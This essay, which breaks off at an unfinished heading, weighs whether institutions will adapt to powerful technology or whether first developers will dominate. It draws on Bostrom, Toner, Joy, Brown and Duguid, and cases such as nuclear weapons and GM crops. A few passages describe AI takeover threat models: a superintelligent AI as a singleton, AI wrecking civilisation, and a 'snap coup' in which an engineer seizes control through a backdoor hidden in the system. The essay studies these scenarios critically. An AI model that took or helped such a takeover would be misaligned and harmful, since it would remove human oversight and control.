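# Will institutions adapt to powerful technology, or will its first developers dominate?

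## What do the two sides claim?

Societies have met many powerful new technologies, from cars and cigarettes to nuclear weapons. People who think about artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what will happen with the next one if somebody is going to build it no matter what others do.

The adaptation claim is that institutions will adjust to powerful technology. People will find out where the harm comes from, legislatures will pass laws, firms will change their habits, and states will sign agreements, so the damage will fall even though the technology stays. The first-developer claim is that the earliest builder will gain a lead that no rival can close, so everyone else will adjust too late or on the winner's terms. The debate predates today's AI. In 2000, the computer scientist Bill Joy and two critics, John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, argued over whether society would respond in time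 to robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology.

Either claim could be true whether the outcome is good or bad. Institutions can adapt only after many people have died, as they did with cars, and a dominant first developer could turn out to be benign.

### The basic terms

Institutional adaptation is change in laws, norms, organisations and defences that reduces the harm a technology does once people are using it. Collisions between cars and pedestrians in Britain rose and then fell, and *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) credits speed limits and road-safety campaigns with part of the drop in deaths. The paper takes as given which AI capabilities exist and how far they have spread, and considers what else society can change. If a criminal uses AI to write convincing scam emails to a company's staff, for example, the company can hide its staff's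 contact details (avoidance), train them to spot the emails (defence), or plant false documents among the real ones so that a successful theft is worth less (remedy). A law against building the email-writing system would not count as adaptation, because it changes the technology rather than society's exposure to it.

A first-mover advantage is a temporary benefit from developing or deploying a technology before rivals do. OpenAI's ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), and later chatbots had to win over people who were already in the habit of using it.

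Lead time is how long a follower takes to reach the level the leader has now. If a company releases a model today and its nearest rival matches that model in nine months, the lead time is nine months, however much the leader has improved by then.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology, or of the knowledge behind it, from its first developer to others. When that knowledge reaches rivals quickly, it erodes the developer's lead. Training the language model GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and Bernardi and colleagues recount that two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. Many writers also use "diffusion" for a slower process, the adoption of a technology across hospitals, banks and ministries. Those who expect adoption to be slow point to regulatory approval, liability, the difficulty of reorganising firms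 and missing infrastructure, which hold it back however capable the systems are. Slow adoption gives institutions time to adapt.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It means technological and other superiority "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", in the wording that Mateusz quotes in *Counter considerations on AI arms races*. A state that could disable every rival's nuclear forces in an afternoon, and then stop anyone from rebuilding them, would have it. This is a very high bar. Two nuclear powers can destroy each other without either being able to rule the other, and the EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination may take much more than a threat of destruction. Mateusz points to the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where far greater strength did not get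 the United States the governments it wanted. (Those wars tell us what a strong state could not do at a price it would accept, which is not quite the same as what it could not do at all.)

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top and no effective rival. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) gives a world dictatorship and a democratic world republic as examples. A decisive strategic advantage is a position from which somebody could create a singleton. A state could hold that advantage and choose not to use it, and states could form a singleton by treaty even if none were ahead of the others.

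Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. If an AI matched a good human researcher in January and far surpassed all of humanity combined by December, the takeoff would have lasted about a year. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long they take: decades or centuries for a slow one, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one. He expected a slow takeoff to give governments time to react. Definitions vary, though. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff by his definition could be too fast for most parliaments to respond in time.

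### Why both claims can be true, or neither

The adaptation claim is about what courts, firms and governments manage to do, while the first-developer claim is about how far a leader is ahead of its followers. A lead can even help institutions adapt. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the gap between the best models and the widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". While it lasts, people can see what criminals will soon be able to do and prepare for it, and she favours modest delays in open release to extend it. There is no time to prepare if the gap closes in weeks, but the leader may come to dominate if it keeps growing.

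If institutions can either adapt or fail to, and a lead can be either decisive or temporary, there are four combinations.

In its pure form, the adaptation claim is that institutions adapt and the first developer's lead is temporary. Suppose a company builds an AI that finds software flaws better than any human expert. It warns the makers of operating systems and hospital equipment, who repair the worst flaws over the following year. By the time rivals and then criminals have similar tools, fewer serious flaws are left to exploit. The company has made a lot of money in the meantime, but it now has competitors.

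Both claims would be false if the first developers' lead were temporary but institutions still failed to adapt. The same tool might reach a dozen developers within two months and anyone with a good computer soon after, while water utilities were still running software from ten years ago. Attacks could then come from everywhere, and nobody would dominate. Toner allows for something like this when she warns that the buffer may prove too short or the repairs too hard. The economist Robin Hanson has described a world in which output doubles within months but no single AI project pulls far ahead of the rest, which would strain institutions badly without producing a winner.

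Both claims are true if the first developer gains a decisive lead and institutions adapt anyway. For example, one state could gain the power to overrule all others while its legislature and courts keep control of its leaders. It could offer other countries a share of the benefits if they accept inspections and halt their own programmes. Harm from the technology would fall, but other countries would be right to feel uneasy, since the leading state could end the arrangement whenever it wanted.

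People who fear the first developer mostly have in mind a future where its lead is decisive and institutions fail. In that future, whoever controls the strongest AI shuts down rival programmes, by threat or by force, and then ignores the bodies that were supposed to oversee it. Even if a law was halfway through parliament, there is no longer anyone to enforce it.

Some combinations are harder to reach than others, because a decisive lead tends to remove the time and the independent actors that adaptation requires. People need time to notice a harm, agree on its cause, write a rule and make others follow it. Independent actors include a court that can rule against the developer, or a foreign government that tries a different policy and gets better results. Bostrom lists what happens today when a single state goes badly wrong: competitors overtake it, other states may invade or intervene, some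 of its people leave, better technology filters in from abroad, and more successful societies give its reformers a model. None of this would happen inside a bad singleton. He also thought, citing Eric Drexler's work on nanotechnology, that an agency with a decisive technological lead could use it to keep others from catching up.

So timing matters a great deal, because institutions may be able to keep a lead from becoming decisive while the gap is small, but may need the leader's permission if they wait. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a study by the economist Tobias Sytsma for the American research organisation RAND, makes a similar point about an economic lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance.

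### Who the first developer might be

"Whoever builds it first" can mean a state, a company, or a small group inside either, and both claims change with the answer.

A state already has an army, a tax base and territory, and its rivals are other states. Adapting to its lead would mostly mean forming alliances, deterring it and negotiating treaties. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote that superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental work) would give "a decisive economic and military advantage". He was writing about states, in *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*.

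A company with powerful models has no army and is subject to some government's jurisdiction. In the discussion under Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Christiano argued that others would more likely confiscate a dominant firm's assets by force than let it take the world's resources. He made an exception for a rapid and unexpected jump in ability. That exception is important because a government has to see what is happening before it can seize anything. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, describe the leading AI laboratories as able to alter global security faster than states can design rules.

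To dominate, a small group of executives, officers or engineers would have to capture an organisation that has already out-built the rest of the world. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes "snap coups", in which, for instance, an engineer takes control of the system through a backdoor they hid in it. It is unclear how long the group would need that control. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale asks whether a few hours could be enough for a rogue employee, or a few days for a military coup. Katja Grace was sceptical that small groups could dominate, writing that even if the United States could have dominated the world with its first atomic bombs, the few people involved would have found it hard to do so for themselves. Her objection seems weaker for an AI that does the work of soldiers and officials, since a small group would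 then depend on fewer people who might refuse.

An AI system, rather than any human, could also hold the advantage. Bostrom counts a superintelligent machine among the possible singletons. In that case, who built it would matter much less, and so would the usual ways of adapting. Toner expects adaptation to be the right approach to human misuse but is much less hopeful here, because people have long experience with the misuse of dangerous tools and none with machines more capable than themselves. Mateusz observes that an AI could take over or wreck civilisation and still be useless to any government that wanted to reorder the world in its own favour.

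### Who holds which view today

Amadori and colleagues sort published statements by researchers, executives and commentators into three doctrines.

People who hold the dominance doctrine expect the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI to gain overwhelming power over everyone else. According to Amadori and colleagues, they assume that superintelligence is possible and may be only years away. They also assume that AI systems will take over AI research, after which any gap between leader and followers can only widen, so a small lead is enough. Finally, they assume that the leader can turn its AI into weapons and defences that cheaply neutralise its opponents, including their nuclear deterrents, and that the people who run the system will stay in control of it.

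Holders of the extinction doctrine accept most of this but reject the last step. They expect the same speed and power, but they think nobody is on course to learn how to control such a system before somebody builds one. As a result, they expect humanity to lose its future or its say in that future.

People who hold the replacement doctrine are a looser group. They expect AI to take over much of the work people do now, usually at a slower pace, but they also expect sovereign states to survive and people to keep taking part in the economy, if only as consumers and owners of capital. Some are optimistic about this, and others expect mass unemployment.

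The claim that first developers will dominate matches the dominance doctrine almost word for word. The claim that institutions will adapt has no matching doctrine in this scheme. The closest is replacement, since a world that still has separate states and a working economy also has the independent actors that adaptation requires, and probably the time. The fit is loose because replacement is a forecast of how much will change, and somebody can accept it and still think that institutions will cope badly. Hope in adaptation also doesn't depend on AI remaining limited. Toner writes about systems that could do catastrophic damage, as do Bernardi and colleagues.

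Amadori and colleagues write as advocates. They are affiliated with ControlAI, a campaign group, and Conjecture, an AI company, and they end by urging international mechanisms to curtail the risks of AI development. But they quote the holders of each view at length, and they admit that the categories overlap. Aschenbrenner, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Yann LeCun fit the dominance, extinction and replacement views fairly well, in that order. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, is harder to place in one category. They cite him on turning a temporary lead into a durable one and on a 10 to 25% chance of catastrophe, and they say one of his essays embodies the replacement view.

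## Are powerful technologies inevitable?

People on both sides usually assume that somebody will build the technology whatever anyone else decides. If that assumption is wrong, people could go without the technology, or at least wait, instead of having to either adapt to it or lose to whoever gets it first.

"Inevitable" can mean that somebody will build a technology sooner or later, that they will build it around a certain date, that it will take a certain form, or that a certain state or company will build it first. The telephone, an example from *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), shows how these differ. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application for a telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a caveat (a notice that an invention was on its way) for a nearly identical design. Without Bell, Americans would probably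 have had telephones within a few years anyway. But nothing guaranteed that the patent would go to Bell, whose application was the fifth filing of the day, rather than to Gray, whose caveat was the thirty-ninth.

The claim that a technology's first developers will dominate makes sense only if it is still undecided who will develop it first. If geography and wealth had already decided this, governments would have no reason to race. The claim that institutions will adapt depends more on when the technology arrives, because institutions can do far more with twenty years' notice than with two.

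### Independent invention

Bell and Gray's case was not unusual. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 discoveries and inventions that several people had made independently. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), the sociologist Robert Merton argued that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools exist and a fair number of researchers are working on the problem, either because society needs an answer or because their science has led them to it.

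The closest thing to an experiment is the case of Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century scientist whose discoveries were largely unknown when he died. *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts, from Merton's earlier work, that other people made the same discoveries independently. Losing his results did not set science back very much in the end.

However, the lists contain only inventions that somebody made, so no matter how many double inventions they include, we cannot use them to tell how often everyone passes over a possible invention. Merton's second condition also leaves more room for choice than the word "inevitable" suggests, because what researchers work on depends partly on who funds them, and governments can fund something else.

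In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) tried to measure multiple discovery across more than 40 million journal articles. They used the disruption index, which is meant to show how far a paper replaces the work it builds on. Its usual form takes the number of later papers that cite the new paper but not its references, subtracts the number that cite both, and divides the result by the number that cite either. If 80 papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite both and 100 cite only the older work, the score is (80 − 20) / 200, or 0.3. Li and colleagues treated papers as multiple discoveries if they independently displaced the same reference. They found that breakthroughs come in such groups, and that a few groups are much larger than Merton's statistical model would predict.

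This probably doesn't add much to the old lists, because two papers can make the same older work obsolete without having discovered the same thing. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) describes the opposite error. If one of two papers reporting a simultaneous discovery cites the other, later papers that cite both lower the citing paper's score, so the index can miss the simultaneous discoveries that Li and colleagues were looking for. A critique from June 2026, *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, rejects the index altogether, arguing that the idea of disruption behind it is too vague.

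The case for multiple invention, if sound, counts against the view that the first developer will dominate. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937, about a month apart. Rivals with the same knowledge and tools tend to finish close together, so the first can dominate only if something makes a short lead decisive. For Bell it was patent law, which gave him exclusive rights to the telephone even though another inventor had filed on the same day.

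### Competition as a selecting force

Bostrom makes a broader argument that does not depend on lists of inventors. His technological completion conjecture is that, unless scientific and technological efforts effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. In his essay *The Future of Humanity*, he named two ways it could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult for anyone ever to develop, or humanity might continue other research and never develop it. The conjecture is about capabilities, so it does not predict which particular machines will provide them. It also sets no dates, so a technology that arrived in 10,000 years would satisfy it. This makes it hard to use in an argument about this century.

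Technological determinism is the view that technology follows its own course and determines social outcomes. Scholars mostly use the term to dismiss other people's arguments. In his 2015 paper *On Technological Determinism*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe tried to develop a defensible version and proposed a mechanism for it, which he called military–economic adaptationism.

The mechanism resembles natural selection. Societies use different technologies and organise themselves around them in different ways, and some of these differences make a society richer or better at war. The stronger societies then conquer the weaker ones, take over their trade, or frighten them into copying. After enough rounds of this, most of the world uses the technologies that give power, even if nobody planned it and most people would have preferred to live without them.

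Dafoe thought that this holds only under certain conditions, and he stressed scale most. Somebody who studies one laboratory over one decade will see people arguing, choosing and getting different results, which is roughly what Brown and Duguid meant when they wrote that technology and society shape each other. Over centuries and across the whole world, competition removes many of those differences. The mechanism also requires real rivals and a technology that gives an advantage over them soon enough to matter. Japan's Tokugawa shoguns restricted firearms for about 250 years, while the country had little to fear from abroad. After American warships arrived in 1853, it rearmed within a few decades.

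Competition makes it likely that someone will acquire any technology that confers great power, but it doesn't determine who. If competition ended, so would the pressure to build such technologies. A singleton, or a treaty that every major power obeyed, could leave a technology unbuilt for as long as that arrangement lasted.

### Why bans might fail

In chapter 12 of *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler asked whether anybody could stop a dangerous technology, the assembler, a molecular machine that could build almost anything, including copies of itself. He considered four ways to stop the research and expected all of them to fail. Individual researchers could refuse to take part, but others would do the work. One country could ban it, but then its rivals would take the lead. Many countries could sign a treaty, but they would struggle to check that nobody was cheating. One power could conquer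 the others and close their laboratories, but in a world with nuclear weapons that would be worse than most of the things it might prevent.

This argument is most convincing for work that fits in a small laboratory and looks like ordinary chemistry. It is less convincing when a project needs huge factories and thousands of staff, since inspectors can find those.

Bill Joy nevertheless called for "relinquishment" in 2000, meaning that people should limit the development of technologies that are too dangerous. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that nobody could give up a field as broad as nanotechnology. It was no single project that a government could cancel, because firms throughout industry were making things smaller for their own reasons. He thought that abandoning such fields would be "economic suicide", and that a ban would push research underground, where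 terrorists and other irresponsible people would have the expertise to themselves. (He probably overstated this. An underground laboratory has trouble hiring and buying equipment, so a ban could still buy years.)

But Kurzweil accepted what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. He supported a proposed guideline that nanotechnologists should never build machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. He also liked a design in which self-copying machines would have to fetch the instructions for copying from a secure central server. So he thought the capability would come regardless, but that people could choose its form.

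Barnett and colleagues go much further, expecting people to end up with much the same inventions, in a similar order and by similar routes, whatever anyone chooses now. Their examples include the British ban on exporting industrial machinery, which smugglers got around, and American restrictions on strong encryption, which collapsed within five years in the 1990s. They also estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it.

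They have a commercial interest in this conclusion, because their company, Mechanize, aims to automate the whole economy. The essay ends with a job advertisement for software engineers, who are more likely to apply if they think that staying away would change nothing. This is a good reason to check the argument, though it does not make the argument wrong.

The essay's claim is narrower than its title. Barnett and colleagues argue that efforts to prevent a technology fail when it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. They admit that governments have held back nuclear power, but explain that coal and gas were available instead. They also admit that human cloning looks like a counterexample, but answer that cloning would take decades or centuries to give anybody a competitive advantage. They concede even more on timing, since they present the choice as one between hastening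 automation and waiting for somebody else to start it.

In his reply, *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago objects that nobody could disprove this claim. If people decline a technology, defenders of the claim can always say that the technology's advantages weren't overwhelming. Drago has a stake too, as co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs, and he wants engineers to build AI that assists workers instead of replacing them. His best example is the wheel. Barnett and colleagues list it among the things that civilisations all arrived at separately, but the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys and never on carts. The Maya built a raised, paved road more than sixty miles long but had no wheeled vehicles to use on it. Some historians point to the lack of draught animals, which Drago finds unconvincing because people could have pushed wheelbarrows.

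His objection is fair, but defenders of the claim could repair it by saying in advance which technologies count as overwhelming and then checking whether anyone has turned one down. Barnett and colleagues have in effect done this by naming nuclear weapons as the true test.

### The record of restraint

The AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, many of which he says still need analysis. His essay on the project, *Paths Untaken* (2022), describes about twenty. Some are hard to reconcile with the idea that inventions appear as soon as they become possible. People had been weaving for five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733. England went without mechanised sawmills for centuries because many people mistakenly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

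In other cases, people decided against a technology. The United States chose not to pursue nuclear-powered cruise missiles. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early plan for a computer network like the internet. Edward Teller proposed a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built.

Katja Grace made a similar list in her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, and has since worked on what she calls resisted technological temptations. In one of her examples, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing around half a million people a year worldwide. The case is useful because the benefits were obvious and no state was threatened by a rival having better vaccines.

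People looking for examples of restraint may count technologies that just weren't much good. A ten-gigaton bomb, for example, has no obvious use to a country whose bombs can already destroy any city. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars in America to the masculine image of the petrol engine and its appeal to people who wanted to go touring, but poor batteries seem at least as good an explanation. He is aware of this problem, but thinks people more often make the opposite mistake of assuming that a cancelled weapon could never have worked, when in fact a government was worried about the risks or wanted to keep to a treaty. He also suspects that many abandoned projects have left no public record.

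His list probably includes some cases that don't belong and leaves out others that do. Checking it requires examining each case to see whether people refused a technology that would have benefited them, delayed it, or had little to gain from it.

### Bombs, embryos and nanofactories

Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for restraint, because a state that builds them immediately gains enormous power. Maas cites a range of about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered, and most of them ended without a lasting arsenal. Sweden worked towards a bomb for about two decades after 1945 and had the scientists and industry to finish it, but stopped in the 1960s. The bomb was competing with the rest of the armed forces for money, many politicians and voters had turned against it, and Swedish leaders had some hope that American weapons would deter a Soviet attack anyway.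 South Africa built six bombs, then dismantled them around 1990, when the Cold War was ending and its government wanted to escape its isolation.

Both countries refused nuclear weapons that they could have had, so competition does not force every state to adopt even a very powerful weapon. But each refused individually, while other states kept their bombs, and Sweden's decision rested partly on that. The two cases therefore don't settle whether all states together could have left the bomb unbuilt. Somebody built one less than seven years after physicists understood fission.

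Heritable gene editing, which makes changes to an embryo's DNA that its descendants can inherit, seems to be a clearer case of people refusing a technology. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. People could already edit embryos, at least crudely, and they kept the practice from spreading.

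But they were not giving up much. The methods were still risky, and most couples who carry a genetic disease can already have a healthy child by screening embryos. A government that wanted a more intelligent population would have to wait decades for the children to grow up. As Barnett and colleagues write about cloning, one generation is too short a time to tell us much about a technology whose benefits take this long to appear. For now, this restraint is a delay. The moral objections are real, but they have not yet been tested against a large reward.

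Drexler's own field, molecular manufacturing, is a third case. Drexler (2006) recalls in *Engines of Creation 2.0* that the technology, which he had thought nobody could stop, became taboo in the United States for a decade. Popular stories about tiny robots that would eat the world had embarrassed the scientists who worked on coatings and small particles, and they responded by dismissing the whole idea as nonsense. When the government launched its multi-billion-dollar National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2001, he says, the organisers invited no speakers on molecular manufacturing and spent nothing on it. The mood changed after he debated the chemist Richard Smalley in print in 2003, and in 2006 a committee of the National Research Council called for experiments.

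Drexler is not a neutral witness, but his story suggests a fifth way to slow a technology, beyond his four from 1986. Funders can decide that a subject is disreputable, without any ban or treaty. It is less clear how much the taboo delayed nanotechnology. Drexler describes the confusion as centred on the United States, and Europe and Asia had nanotechnology programmes at a similar level, yet twenty years later nobody has built the desktop factory he described. Technical difficulty was probably a bigger obstacle than the taboo.

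### What is fixed and what is open

The evidence best supports the claim that somebody will eventually build a capability if it quickly gives large advantages and its users have rivals. None of these cases shows the whole world turning down such a technology. The refusals involved single states or slow rewards, and some involved technologies that may not have worked. Maas is cautious about applying the record to AI. He finds that restraint was easier when a technology needed long development with nothing profitable to sell along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He sees these features as weak or absent in AI.

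The dates when technologies arrive are far less fixed. The United States had the atomic bomb by 1945 because it was at war and spent accordingly, and a peacetime government would probably not have built one as quickly. People's choices have both delayed and sped up AI. According to Maas, early decisions about hardware and funding may have set neural networks back by decades. Drago argues that AI later came sooner because Google published the transformer design behind today's language models and because donors who expected no return paid for OpenAI's first years. Even the computing power that Barnett and colleagues treat as a prerequisite for GPT-4 existed because people had chosen to buy the chips. A shift of ten or twenty years matters little for Bostrom's conjecture, but it could greatly change how much time a parliament has to write a law.

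People have more choice over the form of some technologies than others. Charles Martin Hall in America and Paul Héroult in France found the same way to smelt aluminium in the same year, probably because few other ways worked as well. Electricity can be generated in many ways, and governments subsidised wind and solar power for years before either could compete with coal. The safer version of a technology is most likely to be adopted when it costs little more than the dangerous one. When it costs a lot more, the competition that Dafoe describes works against it. Barnett and colleagues expect AI that assists workers to lose out in this way, because it needs a person present, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms without anyone there.

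This evidence doesn't determine who will be first, so the first-developer claim passes that test. The claim also gives people who believe the technology is coming anyway a reason to try to build it before their rivals, which may itself make it arrive sooner. But the reasons for thinking that somebody will build a technology, such as shared knowledge and many capable competitors, are also reasons to expect the runner-up to be close behind, which is a harder problem for the claim.

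## How do institutions adapt to a technology, and have they done so in time?

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published the essay *Why the future doesn't need us* in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. He argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would be harder to control than nuclear weapons because their products could copy themselves. A single engineered germ or microscopic robot, he warned, could multiply into billions before anyone understood what was happening.

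He also thought the new technologies would be easier to misuse than nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapon takes rare materials, secret knowledge and large factories, but he expected the new technologies to require only knowledge, so a few people could do enormous damage. He expected inspectors to struggle to tell dangerous work from ordinary business, because companies were developing the technologies to make money. He wrote that people were entering the new century with "no plan, no control, no brakes".

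Joy's friend Danny Hillis, a computer designer, told him that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. This didn't comfort Joy. He expected defences to arrive too late, or to be as dangerous as the things they defended against, so he saw giving up the dangerous technologies as the only option left. His model was the American decision to give up biological weapons, and the international ban that followed in 1972. That model is weaker than he suggests, because the Soviet Union signed the ban and then secretly expanded its own programme.

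### What Joy left out

John Seely Brown, then chief scientist at Xerox, and the social scientist Paul Duguid answered him the same year. In a later version of that answer, *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) accuse him of tunnel vision, saying he looked hard at where the technologies were heading but ignored the courts, regulators, customers and protesters who would help decide where they went.

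Their first evidence is a set of bad forecasts. In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer predicted that uranium would soon heat and light every home, and that a nuclear plant the size of a typewriter would power the family car. In 1974, they write, nuclear experts expected about 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but the real number was around 100. They give no source for the 4,000, and it looks too high to be typical. The United Nations' nuclear agency, the IAEA, expected only 400 plants in the whole world by 1980. The American government's best-known forecast from those years was nearer 1,000 for the country by 2000, which was still about ten times too many. Fewer were built because reactors were expensive and difficult to build, neighbours objected to them, coal and gas producers lobbied against them, and governments added safety rules, none of which could be foreseen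 from the physics alone.

Brown and Duguid argue that technology and society keep changing each other, a process they call co-evolution. They apply this idea to self-replication, Joy's main fear, by pointing out that anything that copies itself depends on its surroundings. A germ needs hosts and a nanorobot would need fuel and materials, so people can fight either one by changing its surroundings. People have already fought disease this way by washing their hands, regulating burials and making doctors report infections. Similarly, the internet that quickly spreads computer viruses also distributes the fixes for them.

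They also argued that people invent institutions when the old ones fail. Around 1900, cars, telephones and electric power reached Americans, whose cities were becoming crowded and corrupt. In the following years, Americans passed antitrust laws and founded hundreds of associations, from trade unions to the Red Cross. After 1945, governments set up bodies to deal with nuclear weapons, power and waste.

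This shows that societies respond to technology, but it gives little evidence about whether they respond soon enough. The American Nuclear Regulatory Commission, one of the bodies that Brown and Duguid list, opened in 1975, thirty years after Hiroshima. They claimed only that Joy had no grounds for assuming society would fail, not that it was bound to succeed.

### How their own forecasts turned out

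Brown and Duguid's best example from their own time was genetically modified (GM) crops. In the late 1990s, both supporters and opponents had thought the technology unstoppable. Then European governments put up legal barriers, Indian protesters attacked seed companies, and American firms had to reject grain that might contain StarLink, a GM maize. Aventis, which sold StarLink, had earned less than $1 million from licensing it and was spending hundreds of millions to deal with the contamination. Brown and Duguid quoted a supporter who had declared food biotechnology dead.

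The area planted with GM crops grew about fivefold between 2000 and 2024, according to figures from ISAAA, a body that promotes them. Farmers planted 44.2 million hectares in 2000, and the area then grew every year until 2014 (ISAAA, 2019). ISAAA's figure for 2024, quoted in Human Progress' *The Global Proliferation of GM Crops*, is 218.7 million hectares. The research firm AgbioInvestor counts a little less land but finds the same trend, with a record 216 million hectares in 2025, according to AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data* (2026).

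Still, the backlash kept GM crops out of some places, though it had little effect in others. Inf'OGM, a French outlet critical of GM crops, notes that Brazil, the United States, Argentina and Canada have 85% of the area planted with them, and that soybeans, maize, cotton and rapeseed account for nearly all of it. De Grazia, Rada and Graff report in *Diffusion of Genetically Modified Crop Technology* that most European Union (EU) countries ban growing GM crops, with Spain and Portugal the exceptions.

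The law is still changing in response to the technology, much as Brown and Duguid would expect. Plant breeders can now edit a plant's genes without adding DNA from another species, and in June 2026 the European Parliament adopted new rules for such plants. Authorities will treat an edited plant like a conventional one if it has only a few changes and they could also have come from ordinary breeding (The Brussels Times, *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels, bans in organic production*). Plants with larger changes stay under the old rules, and any member country may still ban growing them.

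But it is less clear that any of this reduced harm. De Grazia and colleagues cite a review of 147 studies in which GM crops raised yields by 21% on average and cut pesticide use by 37%. If those figures are right, Europe's refusal probably cost farmers money and may not have prevented much damage. Plantae's *Global Differences in Regulation of Genetically Modified Crops* attributes the division between countries to what each considers an acceptable risk, rather than to the science. The backlash shows that the public can steer a technology, but not that it will steer it away from the right dangers.

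Brown and Duguid's other forecast, about artificial intelligence, was less accurate. They joked that natural language processing and "strong artificial intelligence" were always just around the next corner. They wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the learning ability, language or common sense of a five-year-old. They cited a robotics conference in 2000 at which experts rated the possibility of robots eventually displacing human beings at zero on a scale from zero to five.

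Anyone with a phone can now talk to a machine in ordinary language, and in 2024 Bernardi and colleagues described the best language models as about as persuasive as humans. People still dispute whether any system counts as strong AI, but machines now surpass a five-year-old in language, at least. Joy's view that computers might be powerful enough for intelligent robots by 2030 looks more accurate than his view that a nanotechnology breakthrough to molecular assemblers was likely within twenty years.

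Brown and Duguid noticed that nobody predicts most booms in digital technology, and that the predicted ones often don't happen. They took this as a reason to distrust alarming forecasts. It is also a reason to worry about adaptation, because a parliament has no warning of a boom that nobody predicted.

### Why institutions fall behind

The sociologist William Ogburn, who helped to compile the list of double inventions, named this delay "cultural lag" in his 1922 book *Social Change*. Machines and materials change first, and the laws and customs needed to live with them change later. His best example was the industrial accident. By about 1870 American factories were injuring many workers, but an injured man still had to sue his employer and prove negligence, under rules that made more sense in a small workshop. States began to pass workers' compensation laws in large numbers only around 1910,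 so for about forty years injured workers and their families mostly paid for the accidents themselves.

Brown and Duguid disliked this way of thinking. In a footnote they criticise the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart for saying that technology was "erupting" while society fell behind, because this assumes that technology has a course of its own. They have a point, since there was no finished compensation law for the states to adopt, and employers, unions and insurers had to fight over who would pay. But people were still injured during those forty years, whether or not technology was driving the change.

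In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge gave a better explanation of why the delay is so hard to avoid, now known as the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people can change it cheaply, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, firms have built factories around it and customers depend on it, so change is slow and expensive.

Governments took decades to remove lead from petrol, and in the meantime children breathed it in and it damaged their brains. American companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923 because lead made engines run more smoothly. Several workers who handled the concentrated additive died the next year, but officials had little evidence about what small amounts in exhaust would do to everyone else, and they let sales continue. By the time the evidence arrived, decades later, car makers had designed their engines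 for leaded petrol and refineries had invested in making it. The United States began to cut the lead in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this, so he advised people to prefer technologies they could later reverse without too much expense or disruption, and to keep alternatives available. This is sensible advice for a government choosing between power stations, but it is harder to follow when rivals are choosing too and the less reversible option gives them an advantage.

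A related difficulty is that technologies change faster than legislatures and courts can, which legal scholars such as Gary Marchant call the pacing problem. In 1986, for example, the US Congress let the police read emails more than 180 days old without a warrant. Storage was expensive then, so legislators assumed that anybody who left a message on a server for six months had abandoned it. People soon kept their whole correspondence on servers, but it took until 2010 for a federal appeals court to rule that the police needed a warrant.

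The problem gets worse as technology speeds up, even if the law gets no slower. Suppose a law takes five years from first draft to enforcement. If the technology doubles in power every two years, it will be nearly six times as powerful when the law takes effect as it was at the first draft. If it doubles every six months, it will be about a thousand times as powerful, and the law may regulate something nobody uses any more.

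The pacing problem is smaller for general laws. A law against fraud covers a scam letter, a scam phone call and a scam email that an AI wrote, and nobody has to amend it for each one. The problem is worst for rules that name a particular device or set a technical threshold, and for harms so new that no existing law covers them.

### The steps of adaptation

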